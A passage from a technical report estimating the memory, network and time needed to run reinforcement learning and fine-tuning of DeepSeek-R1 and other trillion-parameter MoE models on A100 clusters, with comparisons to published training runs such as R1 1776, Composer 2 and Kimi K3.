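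A single rollout can supply answers for several updates. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model, each rollout produced 8,192 answers, which the software split into 16 batches of 512. Large rollouts help on clusters that are slow to switch between generation and training because they reduce the number of switches, but the later batches train on answers from slightly outdated weights.

### Models in memory

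RL can involve up to four models, but GRPO with answers checked by a program needs only two copies of the policy. The table shows how much memory they take at the size of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Purpose | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, training copy | updating the weights | 10.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, plus activations |
| Policy, rollout copy | generating answers | 1.34 TB in BF16, plus a cache |
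| Reference model | computing the drift penalty | 1.34 TB, or none if β is zero |
| Reward model | scoring answers that no program can check | depends on the model |
| Critic | predicting rewards in PPO, an older method | about 10.7 TB, none in GRPO |

The memory figures are the author's calculations. GRPO roughly halves the memory for training because it omits PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. The drift penalty is also optional. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ling Team's report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

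The cache stores the attention data of all earlier tokens so the engine doesn't have to recompute it for each new token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses this data to about 70 KB per token, or 2.3 GB for an answer of 32,768 tokens (author's calculation from the published dimensions). An engine that generates hundreds of long answers at once can need more memory for the cache than for the weights.

Generation and training can share the same GPUs or use separate ones. With shared GPUs, the two phases alternate. DeepSeek's framework does this, moving each phase's models to host memory or disk when the phase ends to make room for the next. The GPUs need only enough memory for the larger phase, but the hosts need a lot of memory and every switch takes time. With separate GPUs, each group keeps its model loaded, and the two phases can overlap. If they don't overlap, one group is always idle.

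### The verl and slime recipes on A100s

verl's settings for DeepSeek-V3 start at 96 H20s. On small clusters the recipe offloads more of the optimizer to host memory. The last column converts each cluster to the number of 80 GB A100s with at least the same total memory, in full nodes of eight.

| H20s with 96 GB | Optimizer offloading fraction | Total GPU memory | A100s with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
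| 96 | 1 | 9.2 TB | 120 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 12.3 TB | 160 |
| 256 | 0 | 24.6 TB | 312 |
| 512 | 0 | 49.2 TB | 616 |

The last two columns are the author's calculations, and the conversion is conservative. In verl's benchmark on 96 H20s, each GPU used 66 GB. That would leave 14 GB free on an 80 GB A100, unless the measurement missed short peaks. So 96 A100s may be enough, and 128 very probably are.

In the same benchmark, the answers averaged 1,960 tokens, and rollout took 1,050 of the 1,700 seconds in a step. The estimates below assume that rollout time depends on memory bandwidth, which is about twice as high on the H20 as on the A100. They also assume that the time for the rest of the step depends on arithmetic speed, which is about twice as high on the A100 as on the H20.

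| Cluster, shared by both phases | Rollout | Rest of the step | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s (measured) | 1,050 s | 650 s | 1,700 s |
| 96 A100s | 2,060 s | 310 s | 2,370 s |
| 128 A100s | 1,540 s | 230 s | 1,780 s |
| 192 A100s | 1,030 s | 150 s | 1,180 s |

The A100 rows are the author's estimates, which are optimistic for the rest of the step because part of that time goes into optimizer updates on the CPUs and moving models in and out of GPU memory. If that part were no faster, 96 A100s would need about 2,710 seconds per step. Either way, 128 A100s should take about half an hour, roughly as long as 96 H20s, so a run of 200 steps would take four days. Steps take correspondingly longer for reasoning models, which write much longer answers than these.

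The second recipe, THUDM's *DeepSeek R1 with 128xH100*, uses the slime framework and allows answers of up to 32,000 tokens. It trains in BF16 and generates in FP8. During training, it spreads each layer's experts over 32 GPUs and splits long answers among four groups of GPUs. During generation, 64 GPUs serve one copy of the model.

The training phase should fit on 128 A100s, which have the same 80 GB of memory as H100s. The rollout phase uses more memory than on H100s because the weights take about 21 GB per GPU in BF16, compared with about 10 GB in FP8. The recipe reserves 70% of GPU memory for weights and cache, so the cache gets about 35 GB instead of 45 GB, and fewer answers fit at a time. An A100 also takes 3.3 times as long to read the BF16 weights as an H100 takes to read them in FP8, and its BF16 arithmetic is 3.2 times slower. A step should therefore take a little over three times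 as long as on H100s, however the time is split between the two phases (author's calculation). The guide gives no step times, so this ratio can't be converted into an actual duration. The guide also relies on DeepEP for traffic between nodes in both phases, so an A100 owner has to use other communication software or keep the experts inside each node.

Both recipes use far more host memory than supervised fine-tuning requires. verl's benchmark took 1.5 TB on each of 12 nodes, or 27 bytes per parameter, and slime's recipe takes 1.4 to 1.5 TB on each of 16 nodes, or 33 to 36 bytes per parameter. If the totals stay the same on a larger cluster, verl's recipe needs 1.1 TB on each of 16 A100 nodes. Servers with 2 TB have enough memory for either recipe. With 1 TB servers, verl's recipe would need more than 18 nodes and slime's more than 24 (author's calculation).

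### A direct figure for A100s

Songlin Jiang, a maintainer of verl, states in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (2026) that full-parameter RL on Kimi K2-Thinking, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, needs at least 288 A100s with 80 GB each. Of these, 256 train the model and 32 generate answers. The figure assumes BF16, texts of 4,000 tokens and no offloading. It comes from a set of slides that show no such run, and Jiang uses it to argue for training adapters instead.

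The number agrees with the accounting for supervised fine-tuning. The 256 training GPUs have 20.5 TB of memory, or 19.7 bytes per parameter, which covers the usual 16 to 18 bytes and leaves 7 to 15 GB per GPU for activations. The 32 rollout GPUs have 2.56 TB for 2.08 TB of weights. At the same ratios, a 671-billion-parameter model needs 165 GPUs for training and 21 for rollout. Rounded up to full nodes, that is 168 and 24, or 192 A100s in 24 nodes (author's calculation). A real layout may need a few more, since DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts divide evenly among 32 GPUs but not among 24.

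Jiang's layout saves memory by splitting the attention matrices across 64 GPUs instead of duplicating them, but this slows it down by sending tensor-parallel traffic over InfiniBand in every layer. The layout also divides the work very unevenly. By the estimates above, 24 A100s would need about 8,200 seconds to generate the answers in verl's benchmark, while the other 168 would need only three minutes to train on them. If all 192 did both tasks, a step would take about 20 minutes instead of more than two hours (author's calculation). A small A100 cluster with enough host memory should therefore use the same GPUs for both phases.

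### DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement gives the computing time for a complete RL run at this size. The company first trained R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by RL alone, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 then took about 80 hours on the same GPUs. Creating data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours, which brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used A100s only for preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model.

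The H800 has 1.64 times the memory bandwidth of an A100 and 3.17 times its BF16 speed. Converting the run by each ratio gives a range for 512 A100s:

| Model | 512 H800s | 512 A100s, by bandwidth | 512 A100s, by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 198 hours | 325 hours | 628 hours |
| R1 | 80 hours | 131 hours | 254 hours |
| Both | 12 days | 19 days | 37 days |

The estimates in this paragraph are the author's calculations. If rollout took 50 to 80% of the time and slowed by the bandwidth ratio, while training slowed by the arithmetic ratio, both runs together would take 23 to 28 days. The estimate rises to about 40 days if DeepSeek used FP8, which halves the weight data that the GPU has to read during rollout and gained 22% in NVIDIA's training benchmark. An A100 cluster's InfiniBand is half as fast as an H800 cluster's, so it shouldn't push the total far beyond this range.

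An owner of 512 A100s could therefore repeat R1's reinforcement learning in one to two months, and an owner of 256 in two to three. The full range is 234,000 to 451,000 A100-hours before any allowance for FP8. At the Ling Team's price of 10 yuan per hour, that would cost 2.3 to 4.5 million yuan (author's calculation). Failed runs and experiments would add to this. Many RL projects could be much shorter because they start from a model that can already reason.

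### Copying the weights

After each update, the inference engine needs the new weights, which take up 1.34 TB in BF16. If training and inference share GPUs, most of the weights are handed over locally. If they use separate GPUs, the weights have to cross the network, and the transfer method matters more than the hardware. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's report on its RL framework, compares two methods on H100s. In a broadcast, one sender transmits every weight to all rollout GPUs, including those that don't need it. In peer-to-peer transfer, many training GPUs send at once, and each rollout GPU receives only the weights it needs.

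| Model | Nodes for training and for rollout | Broadcast | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters | 16 each | 58.3 s | 8.5 s |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion parameters | 32 each | 53.3 s | 7.2 s |

The Ling Team also reports a transfer time of less than 10 seconds for Ring-1T. Even if transfers took twice as long on A100 nodes with eight network cards each, a peer-to-peer transfer would add about 1% to a half-hour step, and a broadcast about 7% (author's calculation).

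Miles can also pass weight updates through a shared file system, which suits clusters without a fast common network. The training software compares the new weights with the previous version and saves only the bytes that changed. The rollout servers keep generating while they patch their local copies, and pause only to reload.

This saves a lot of traffic because RL changes weights very slowly. At a learning rate of 0.000002, which the Ling Team used for Ring-1T, a weight near 0.02 would need about 60 steps in the same direction to reach the next BF16 number. At most about one such weight in 60 therefore changes in the rounded copy at each step (author's calculation). The remaining updates accumulate in the FP32 master weights until they are large enough to change the rounded value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) treats this delay as a defect, because the model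 that generates the answers lags behind the one being trained.

### Why the two engines disagree

An inference engine and a training program can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they have the same weights. They add numbers in different orders, use different kernels and split the work differently, so their rounding errors differ. GRPO assumes that the answers come from the model it is updating, so these differences make the update slightly wrong, and the errors can build up until the run collapses.

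Expert routing makes the problem worse. If two experts are almost tied for eighth place in a layer, a difference in the last digit of a score is enough for rollout to use one and training the other. The token then passes through different weights, which changes the input to every later layer. The update may adjust an expert that was not used to generate the answer instead of the one that was.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. They had the model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then passed the same 20 million tokens through Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the SGLang and Megatron probabilities was 0.0015, compared with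 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

Their remedy is router replay, in which the inference engine records the experts chosen for each token in each layer and the training software reuses those choices. The training software still computes the experts' weights g from its own scores, so the router continues to learn. Replay halved the divergence to 0.00075 and cut the share of tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two programs to a tenth. In one test, ordinary GRPO collapsed after 120 steps, and adding replay prevented this.

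For DeepSeek-V3, the record for a 32,768-token answer takes up about 61 MB, or 31 GB for 512 answers (author's calculation). How much time replay adds depends on the software. *Relax* (2026), which describes another RL framework, reports that replay lengthened a step by 32% in verl but by only 1.9% in Relax, which moves the records in the background. Replay can also fail without an error message. Jiang describes a bug in which the engine had duplicated busy experts to balance the load and recorded the duplicates' ID numbers, so training used completely wrong experts.

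Other remedies leave the routes alone and correct the update. They compute the ratio k of a token's probability in training to its probability in rollout, and multiply the token's contribution by k. An exact correction can be very noisy, since a few tokens have enormous ratios, so the methods limit it in different ways:

- Truncated importance sampling caps k at a fixed value, such as 2.
- IcePop, the Ling Team's method, ignores tokens with k below 0.5 or above 5. Without it, the mismatch and the size of the gradients grew rapidly in Ring-1T's training; with it, the run was stable.
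- Calibrated importance sampling caps k at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in training and λ is a constant. The cap is tighter for tokens of which the model is nearly certain, because even a small change in their ratio indicates a large disagreement.

The last method comes from *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026). It had the highest average score of the methods they compared on three MoE models. They ran each experiment on a single node with eight 80 GB A100s, four for generation and four for training, so RL on MoE models works on these chips at a small scale.

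*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch also depends on the weights reached during training, and that smaller updates suppress it. Lowering the learning rate is therefore a simple remedy to try on any hardware.

### Whether BF16 rollout on A100s helps

A100s use BF16 for both rollout and training, which avoids the mismatch between the two that LMSYS found with FP8 rollout. Some engines can store weights in 8 bits and convert them to BF16 for the calculation. This would speed up rollout on A100s, but rounding the weights would bring back the mismatch.

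Using the same number format for training and inference doesn't remove the other causes of mismatch. Ma and colleagues found routing differences without any FP8 quantization, and Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to BF16 itself in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has three more bits for the digits than BF16, which makes it eight times as precise. When Qi, Liu and colleagues switched both phases to FP16, the mismatch almost disappeared and training became more stable, including in a test with an MoE model.

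A100s compute in FP16 as fast as in BF16, so they can use this remedy. But FP16 has a much smaller range, with a maximum of about 65,000. The software has to scale up the loss to keep small gradients from becoming zero, and intermediate results too large for the format would spoil a training step. DeepSeek trained V3 in formats with a larger effective range, and Qi and colleagues used far smaller models, so a cluster owner would have to test FP16 on the full model first.

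A100s may be especially prone to divergence between vLLM and the training software. *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a set of online notes, lists a divergence of 0.01 to 1 on A100s, compared with 0.001 to 0.01 on L20s and 0.0005 to 0.001 on H20s. The figures are second-hand and seem to come from a post by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who saw four RL runs of a 14-billion-parameter model collapse on L20s. They have since revised the post and narrowed its claims. If the ranking is correct, the cause is more likely to be the kernels that the software selects for each chip than the chip's arithmetic, and a software update could fix it. Yu and colleagues' experiments show that A100 runs need not collapse.

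The strictest solution is to make both engines produce identical probabilities. Miles can do this, but it requires FlashAttention-3, an attention kernel for Hopper GPUs, and so far works only for two small dense models. BF16 rollout lets A100 users avoid the part of the mismatch caused by FP8, but they still need router replay or a correction, and they should measure the mismatch before a long run.

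### Asynchronous training and mixed clusters

In a synchronous run, training starts only when the last answer is complete. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. Adding GPUs speeds up the batch as a whole but does little to speed up these long answers, because the engine has to generate their tokens one after another.

If 32 A100s serve one copy of R1 and the batch is large enough to use all the experts, each GPU must read 42 GB of weights for every token. That takes 21 milliseconds, so an answer of 32,000 tokens takes at least 11 minutes. On 32 H100s with FP8 weights, the minimum is a little over three minutes (author's calculation). GPUs that have finished their own answers are idle while such a long answer is generated.

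Asynchronous RL lets the next answers start before the current batch is finished. Generation runs continuously, and the training software takes whatever answers are complete. Some of them then come from older weights than the ones in training, so the software limits their age:

current version − version that wrote the answer ≤ K

A larger K keeps more GPUs busy, but the answers stay less close to the current model. The frameworks also handle long answers differently. In the Ling Team's method, unfinished answers pause at the end of a step and continue with the new weights. This made rollout 2.5 times as fast and whole steps 1.5 times as fast. However, the engine may have to recompute the cache for all the text generated so far when it resumes an answer, and this is slower on A100s because it takes a lot of arithmetic.

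Hu and colleagues avoid the recomputation by keeping several versions of the weights on different groups of GPUs, so that the version that starts an answer also finishes it. On open benchmarks, their system was up to 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training. It also trained an MoE model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of accelerators. A small A100 cluster may not have room for several copies of R1, since each needs at least 17 GPUs.

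*Miles v0.1* describes an asynchronous full-parameter run with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The run used 64 of NVIDIA's recent GB300 GPUs, half for generation and half for training, and a typical step of 64 long coding sessions took 263 seconds. The optimizer state took up 279 GB per training GPU, more than even these GPUs can hold, so the Miles software kept it on local disks. Miles supports A100s with its FP8 features switched off, but RadixArk reports no run of this size on them.

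Asynchronous RL appeals to A100 owners mainly because rollout can run on a different type of GPU. H20s suit rollout because they have faster memory. In verl's benchmark, 96 H20s needed 1,050 seconds for rollout. If they handled only rollout while 128 A100s trained, a step would take about 1,050 seconds, compared with 1,780 for the A100s alone (author's estimate). The A100s would still be idle three-quarters of the time, so adding more rollout GPUs would speed up the run almost proportionally. The added GPUs can be in a different building if updates go through a shared file system.

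Using different chips for the two phases may increase the mismatch, because the kernels then differ as well as the software. Answers generated with older weights also increase it. The corrections described above account for both sources because they only compare probabilities, whereas router replay corrects only routing differences. In the GLM-5.2 run, RadixArk left router replay off and relied on truncated importance sampling, and the divergence stayed roughly constant over 100 steps.

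## What released post-trained models show about hardware

Several companies have retrained DeepSeek-R1 or larger open models, but most disclose more about their data than about their GPUs. Perplexity and Microsoft released versions of R1 in early 2025 with no hardware information in their model cards. Three projects from 2026 trained every weight of models with 1 to 2.8 trillion parameters, and their developers explain their methods in much more detail. None used A100s, so their value to A100 owners depends on how much of each method needs newer chips.

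### Retrained versions of R1

Perplexity, the US company behind an AI search engine, released R1 1776 in February 2025, about a month after R1, to offer a model that answers questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1's censorship is in the downloadable weights, so it remains when people run R1 on their own servers instead of using DeepSeek's online chatbot. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. On 97.3% of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard pro-China answer, and on the rest it refused.

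*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made its fine-tuning data. Experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognize text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 user prompts, left out any with personal information, and wrote factual answers that included reasoning in R1's style. Perplexity has not disclosed the sources of these answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company fine-tuned R1 with NVIDIA's NeMo 2.0 software, according to eWeek.

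Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models as judges. They rated every answer from R1 1776 uncensored, whereas the original model had censored about 85%. Scores on three of four public benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the fourth, AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop equal to about a third of one problem (author's calculation).

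When Microsoft released *MAI-DS-R1*, its own retrained version of R1, in April 2025, it also tested R1 1776. It used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that the original R1 blocked, and reported that both retrained models answered 99.3% of them. (The model card's summary says "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked".) Microsoft wrote the test itself, but as a competitor it had no reason to favor R1 1776, so the result supports Perplexity's claim. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become much worse at mathematics problems in Chinese. Perplexity's four named benchmarks are in English and would not have shown this.

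Tests of political censorship can give misleading results if they include harmful requests, which most models refuse. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of a public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics. Microsoft measured refusals of political and harmful requests separately. On 320 requests from a test of harmful behaviour, its model gave fewer harmful answers than R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft trained the model on 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and about 350,000 of its own examples in many languages.

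| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 40,000 | about 460,000 |
| All weights or an adapter | not stated in the model card | not stated in the model card |
| Type and number of GPUs | not stated in the model card | not stated in the model card |
| Time for one pass on 256 A100s | 13–23 minutes | 2.6–4.3 hours |

The times are the author's estimates for full-parameter training, based on 2,000 tokens per example and the A100 speeds assumed earlier. Among the other published accounts, The Decoder and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describe Perplexity's data but don't mention GPUs. NeMo can train either all the weights or an adapter, so its use doesn't establish which was trained. In a separate data summary, Microsoft (2025) says training began in March 2025 but doesn't name the hardware.

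Perplexity's training would have been short even on A100s, so its quick release doesn't imply a large cluster of new GPUs. Most of the month probably went into preparing data and testing. Neither model shows that A100s are enough or provides evidence against them.

The San Francisco start-up Deep Cogito released another 671-billion-parameter model built on DeepSeek's in 2025. It used a method called iterated distillation and amplification, in which the model uses extra computation to find better answers and then trains to produce them directly. The company said its first eight models, from 3 to 671 billion parameters, cost less than $3.5 million in total. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for up to 1.75 million GPU-hours, about 12 times what DeepSeek used for R1's post-training (author's calculation), so the limit is too high to narrow down which hardware the company used.

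Some other variants come from merging existing models or editing their weights directly. Neither method requires gradient training, so these variants don't show what hardware can train the models.

### What the weights can reveal

The size and format of the released files don't show whether Perplexity or Microsoft trained all the weights. A developer who trains an adapter can add it to the original weights and publish the sum, W + BA. The result has 671 billion parameters in BF16, just like a fully retrained model.

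Anyone can compare the retrained model with the original R1 by converting the original matrices to BF16 and subtracting them from the retrained ones. If a rank-16 adapter made the changes, each difference has rank 16 at most, apart from rounding errors. Full-parameter training usually produces differences of much higher rank. A matrix that didn't change was probably frozen.

Individual unchanged weights are weaker evidence, because a short full-parameter run can leave many of the published weights as they were. At the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that ScienceOne used in most of its runs, 160 steps move a weight by at most about 0.00003, which is half of what it takes to change the BF16 value of a weight near 0.02 (author's calculation). Even a clear result would identify only the training method, because the GPUs used can't be determined from the weights.

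### Three larger runs in 2026

The developers of three later projects state that they trained all the weights. Cursor, a US company that makes a programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) explain how their company, Applied Compute, adapted its training service to K3. The third project, *SLAI T-Rex*, trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro to turn written descriptions of planning problems into programs that a mathematical solver can run.

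| | Composer 2 | Applied Compute's K3 run | SLAI T-Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training | continued pre-training, SFT and RL | RL | continued pre-training and SFT |
| Data | mostly code, then realistic programming tasks | a long programming task | planning problems, with about 10,000 examples for SFT |
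| Chips | NVIDIA B300 | NVIDIA B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Measured effect | 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark | 50 steps in a day matched several days' training of a model with about 300 billion parameters | average of four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3% |

Neither Feng and Bertoncini nor the main text of Cursor's report gives a total number of GPUs. The Shenzhen city government says the V4-Pro cluster had at least 1,000 Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*.

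The size of Cursor's improvement depends on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7% when Cursor ran both models in its own software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%, but Moonshot reports 73.0% for the original K2.5, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. Cursor's own benchmark uses tasks from its engineers' work, so it is closest to what the company trained for.

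Continued pre-training contributed to the result. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pre-training loss led to better results after RL. Cursor tested this by giving a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pre-training before identical RL runs. An A100 owner who wants a similar gain should therefore budget for more than a short SFT run.

For a narrow subject, a small dataset can be enough. The T-Rex team compared 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 SFT examples on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 50,000-example set was no better overall than the 10,000-example set, and it scored four percentage points lower on one benchmark. Correcting errors in the 10,000 examples and adding short checks to the reasoning raised the scores on all four benchmarks. For V4-Pro, SFT alone accounted for most of the gain, raising the average score to 76.7%.

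### Fitting trillion-parameter models into memory

Applied Compute keeps K3's BF16 weights on the GPUs and the optimizer state in host memory. The master weights take 4 bytes per parameter and the two BF16 moments take another 4. Standard offloading software adds an FP32 copy of all the gradients, which brings the total to 12 bytes per parameter, or 33.6 TB for K3. Feng and Bertoncini avoid storing most of that copy by transferring the gradients in chunks, with the CPU updating the weights for one chunk before it needs the next. Adam updates every weight separately, so chunking doesn't change the result. Host memory use falls to a little over 22.4 TB (author's calculation).

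The company's checkpoints take up about 28 TB, or 10 bytes for each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, which matches the combined size of the BF16 weights, master weights and BF16 moments (author's calculation). Saving one would take 75 to 90 minutes at the 5 to 6 GB/s that Feng and Bertoncini measured on shared file systems. They made the writes 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast by bypassing the operating system's file cache. The bypass needs no special GPU, and it also saves host memory, which is scarce on servers that use most of it for offloading.

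Activations needed a separate solution. In K3's experts, PyTorch would store six FP32 copies of an intermediate result for the backward pass. With 100,000 tokens on each GPU, 16 experts per token and 3,072 numbers per expert, these copies take up

100,000 × 16 × 3,072 × 4 bytes × 6 = 118 GB

An A100 could not hold even this one layer's copies. Applied Compute stores only the BF16 input, about 20 GB, and recomputes the rest in small pieces. An A100 would also have to process fewer tokens at a time; with 16,000, the stored input takes about 3 GB (author's calculation). Together, the improvements to activations and gradients cut the GPUs needed for one training copy of the model by about 40%.

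None of these measures depends on the B300's number formats. K3's BF16 weights would take 22 GB per GPU if spread over 256 A100s in 32 nodes, and the optimizer state would take 0.7 TB of host memory per node. This would leave 58 GB per GPU for gradients, activations and working space (author's calculation). Offloading therefore removes much of the memory problem, though the calculation doesn't prove that K3 would train on such a cluster.

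The T-Rex run is better evidence that 80 GB per A100 is enough, given enough GPUs, because its chips had only 64 GB each. Memory use peaked at 52 to 55 GB on the chips the team measured, with the optimizer state in host memory. V4-Pro is also more than twice the size of R1.

The reported 1,000 chips are hard to convert into A100s because the sources may count chips differently. An Ascend 910C combines two processors with 64 GB each. The T-Rex team seems to count each processor as a chip, while the city government may count each pair as one. The cluster therefore had at least 64 TB of memory if the figure counts processors, or 128 TB if it counts pairs, equal to the memory of 800 or 1,600 A100s with 80 GB each. At 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro needs only 25.6 TB before activations (author's calculation), so a smaller cluster than the one the team used might have been enough.

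The team's V4-Flash runs are closer in scale to a typical A100 cluster. The team trained the 284-billion-parameter model on 128 of the 64 GB processors in eight nodes, which together had about as much memory as 103 A100s (author's calculation). One SFT run completed 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. For continued pre-training on texts of 65,536 tokens, the team split each text among 16 processors, recomputed all activations and offloaded the optimizer state. All three methods are available on A100s.

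Composer 2 trained on even longer texts, up to 256,000 tokens in one phase. During RL, Cursor split each text among eight GPUs, which would put 32,000 tokens of a 256,000-token text on each GPU. With full recomputation, storing the inputs of K2.5's 61 layers would take 28 GB on each GPU, a tenth of a B300's memory but a third of an A100's. Splitting the text among 32 A100s would reduce this to 7 GB.

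That split would send attention data between nodes, but Cursor's method keeps the traffic small because its GPUs exchange the data in compressed form and expand it locally. For 256,000 tokens, the compressed data is about 300 MB per layer, which a 200 Gbit/s network card can receive in 12 milliseconds. Computing attention over that many tokens takes much longer (author's calculation).

### Number formats and missing kernels

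Cursor's software would not run on A100s. It did its continued pre-training in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. In RL, the model's experts use NVFP4, a 4-bit format, for the forward pass and MXFP8 for the backward pass. Cursor wrote its kernels only for Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B300.

Cursor generates answers in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, because it is fast, and the forward pass in training has to use the same format. Training diverged with the usual version of NVFP4, which has one main scaling factor for a whole matrix, so Cursor had to give every token its own factor. Training also diverged after about 100 steps when the conversion to NVFP4 used a fast, approximate form of division. An A100 cluster that uses BF16 throughout would be slower but would avoid both problems.

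Applied Compute's run is closer to what an A100 can do because it trained in BF16. It generated answers with K3's experts in MXFP4, another 4-bit format. Feng and Bertoncini found the mismatch between rollout and training was about as large as with a BF16 rollout. They suggest this is because only 47% of K3's active parameters are in 4 bits. In GLM-5.2, about 97% of active parameters are in low precision.

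Using 4-bit weights could help A100 owners, for whom rollout is the slow phase. A BF16 copy of K3 needs four B300 nodes, while a 4-bit copy can fit in one. By total memory, the BF16 copy would need 14 A100 nodes and the 4-bit copy four (author's calculation). An A100 would have to convert the 4-bit weights to BF16 before computing with them, as with 8-bit weights. The owner would still have to measure the mismatch, since Applied Compute's engine also used 8-bit activations in the experts.

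Huawei's chips, like the A100, lack the ready-made kernels that NVIDIA's newest GPUs have for recent models. V4-Pro reached only 11.7% MFU with the open-source software the T-Rex team started with. Better parallelism, scheduling and kernels raised this to 34.2%. The model's sparse attention took about a quarter of the computing time, and much of the rest went into small operations that mostly moved data. Combining several of these operations into one kernel made one activation function 8.9 times as fast.

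AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites kernels, checks their results and measures their speed on the real chips, did part of the work. It made 14 operations 2.06 times as fast on average and sped up the backward pass of sparse attention by up to 24%. A similar agent could write the DeepSeek-V4 kernels that A100s lack. That might be easier, because far more public code exists for NVIDIA's GPUs than for Huawei's chips.

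New models also bring errors unrelated to the chip. K3 lets each token draw on its own representations from earlier layers, and inference engines speed this up by multiplying two sets of weights together once, when they load the model. RL changes the weights after every step, so the stored product becomes outdated. Applied Compute's rollouts were silently wrong until the company recomputed the product at every weight transfer. Anyone who moves a new model to older GPUs will probably find such errors as well as missing kernels.

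### Why the Ascend network limits the comparison

The T-Rex team used Huawei's CloudMatrix384 SuperPOD, which connects 384 Ascend chips through a network much faster than ordinary InfiniBand. The benefit is clear in the team's breakdown of a training step before most of the improvements:

| Traffic | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism, including waiting | 19.2% |
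| Expert parallelism | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2% |

Expert traffic was a minor problem for the T-Rex team, so the team could choose a pipeline schedule that reduces idle time and uses little memory. It rejected DualPipeV, which hides expert traffic behind computation but would have needed much more memory. On H100s with experts spread across eight nodes, NVIDIA found that expert traffic alone took 40 to 60% of training time before optimization. Expert traffic would also be a major problem on an A100 cluster with experts spread across nodes, and the owner might have to accept DualPipeV's higher memory use.

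An A100 at 34.2% MFU would compute at 107 TFLOPS. By the bandwidth test in DeepSeek's V4 report, each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for 4.6 TFLOPS of expert computation in V4-Pro, whose experts have a width of 3,072, with BF16 in both directions. An A100 with its own 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand card could then sustain 115 TFLOPS, just above the target, if all the traffic overlapped with computation. With one card per node, each A100 would be limited to 14 TFLOPS, or less than 5% of its peak (author's calculation). The T-Rex result is therefore a plausible target for a well-connected A100 cluster, but a poorly connected one would have to keep each layer's experts inside a node.

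Cursor trained Composer 2 with such a layout on NVIDIA hardware. It spread each layer's experts over only eight GPUs, which can all be in one node, and used full sharding to divide the weights further. On A100 nodes with eight network cards, the three transfers of K2.5's weights would take about 31 seconds per micro-batch. Each GPU would have to process about 20,000 tokens in that time to stay busy (author's calculation). Long programming sessions can realistically supply that many tokens, but short SFT examples would need large micro-batches.

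Rollout can work over a much slower connection. Cursor generated answers in the United States and Europe and sent weight updates through ordinary cloud storage. Each compressed update was only a few gigabytes. At 10 Gbit/s, 5 GB takes four seconds to send, while the complete BF16 weights would take 28 minutes (author's calculation). An organization with several small A100 clusters could therefore use one for training and the rest for rollout.

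### Very large models trained on A100s

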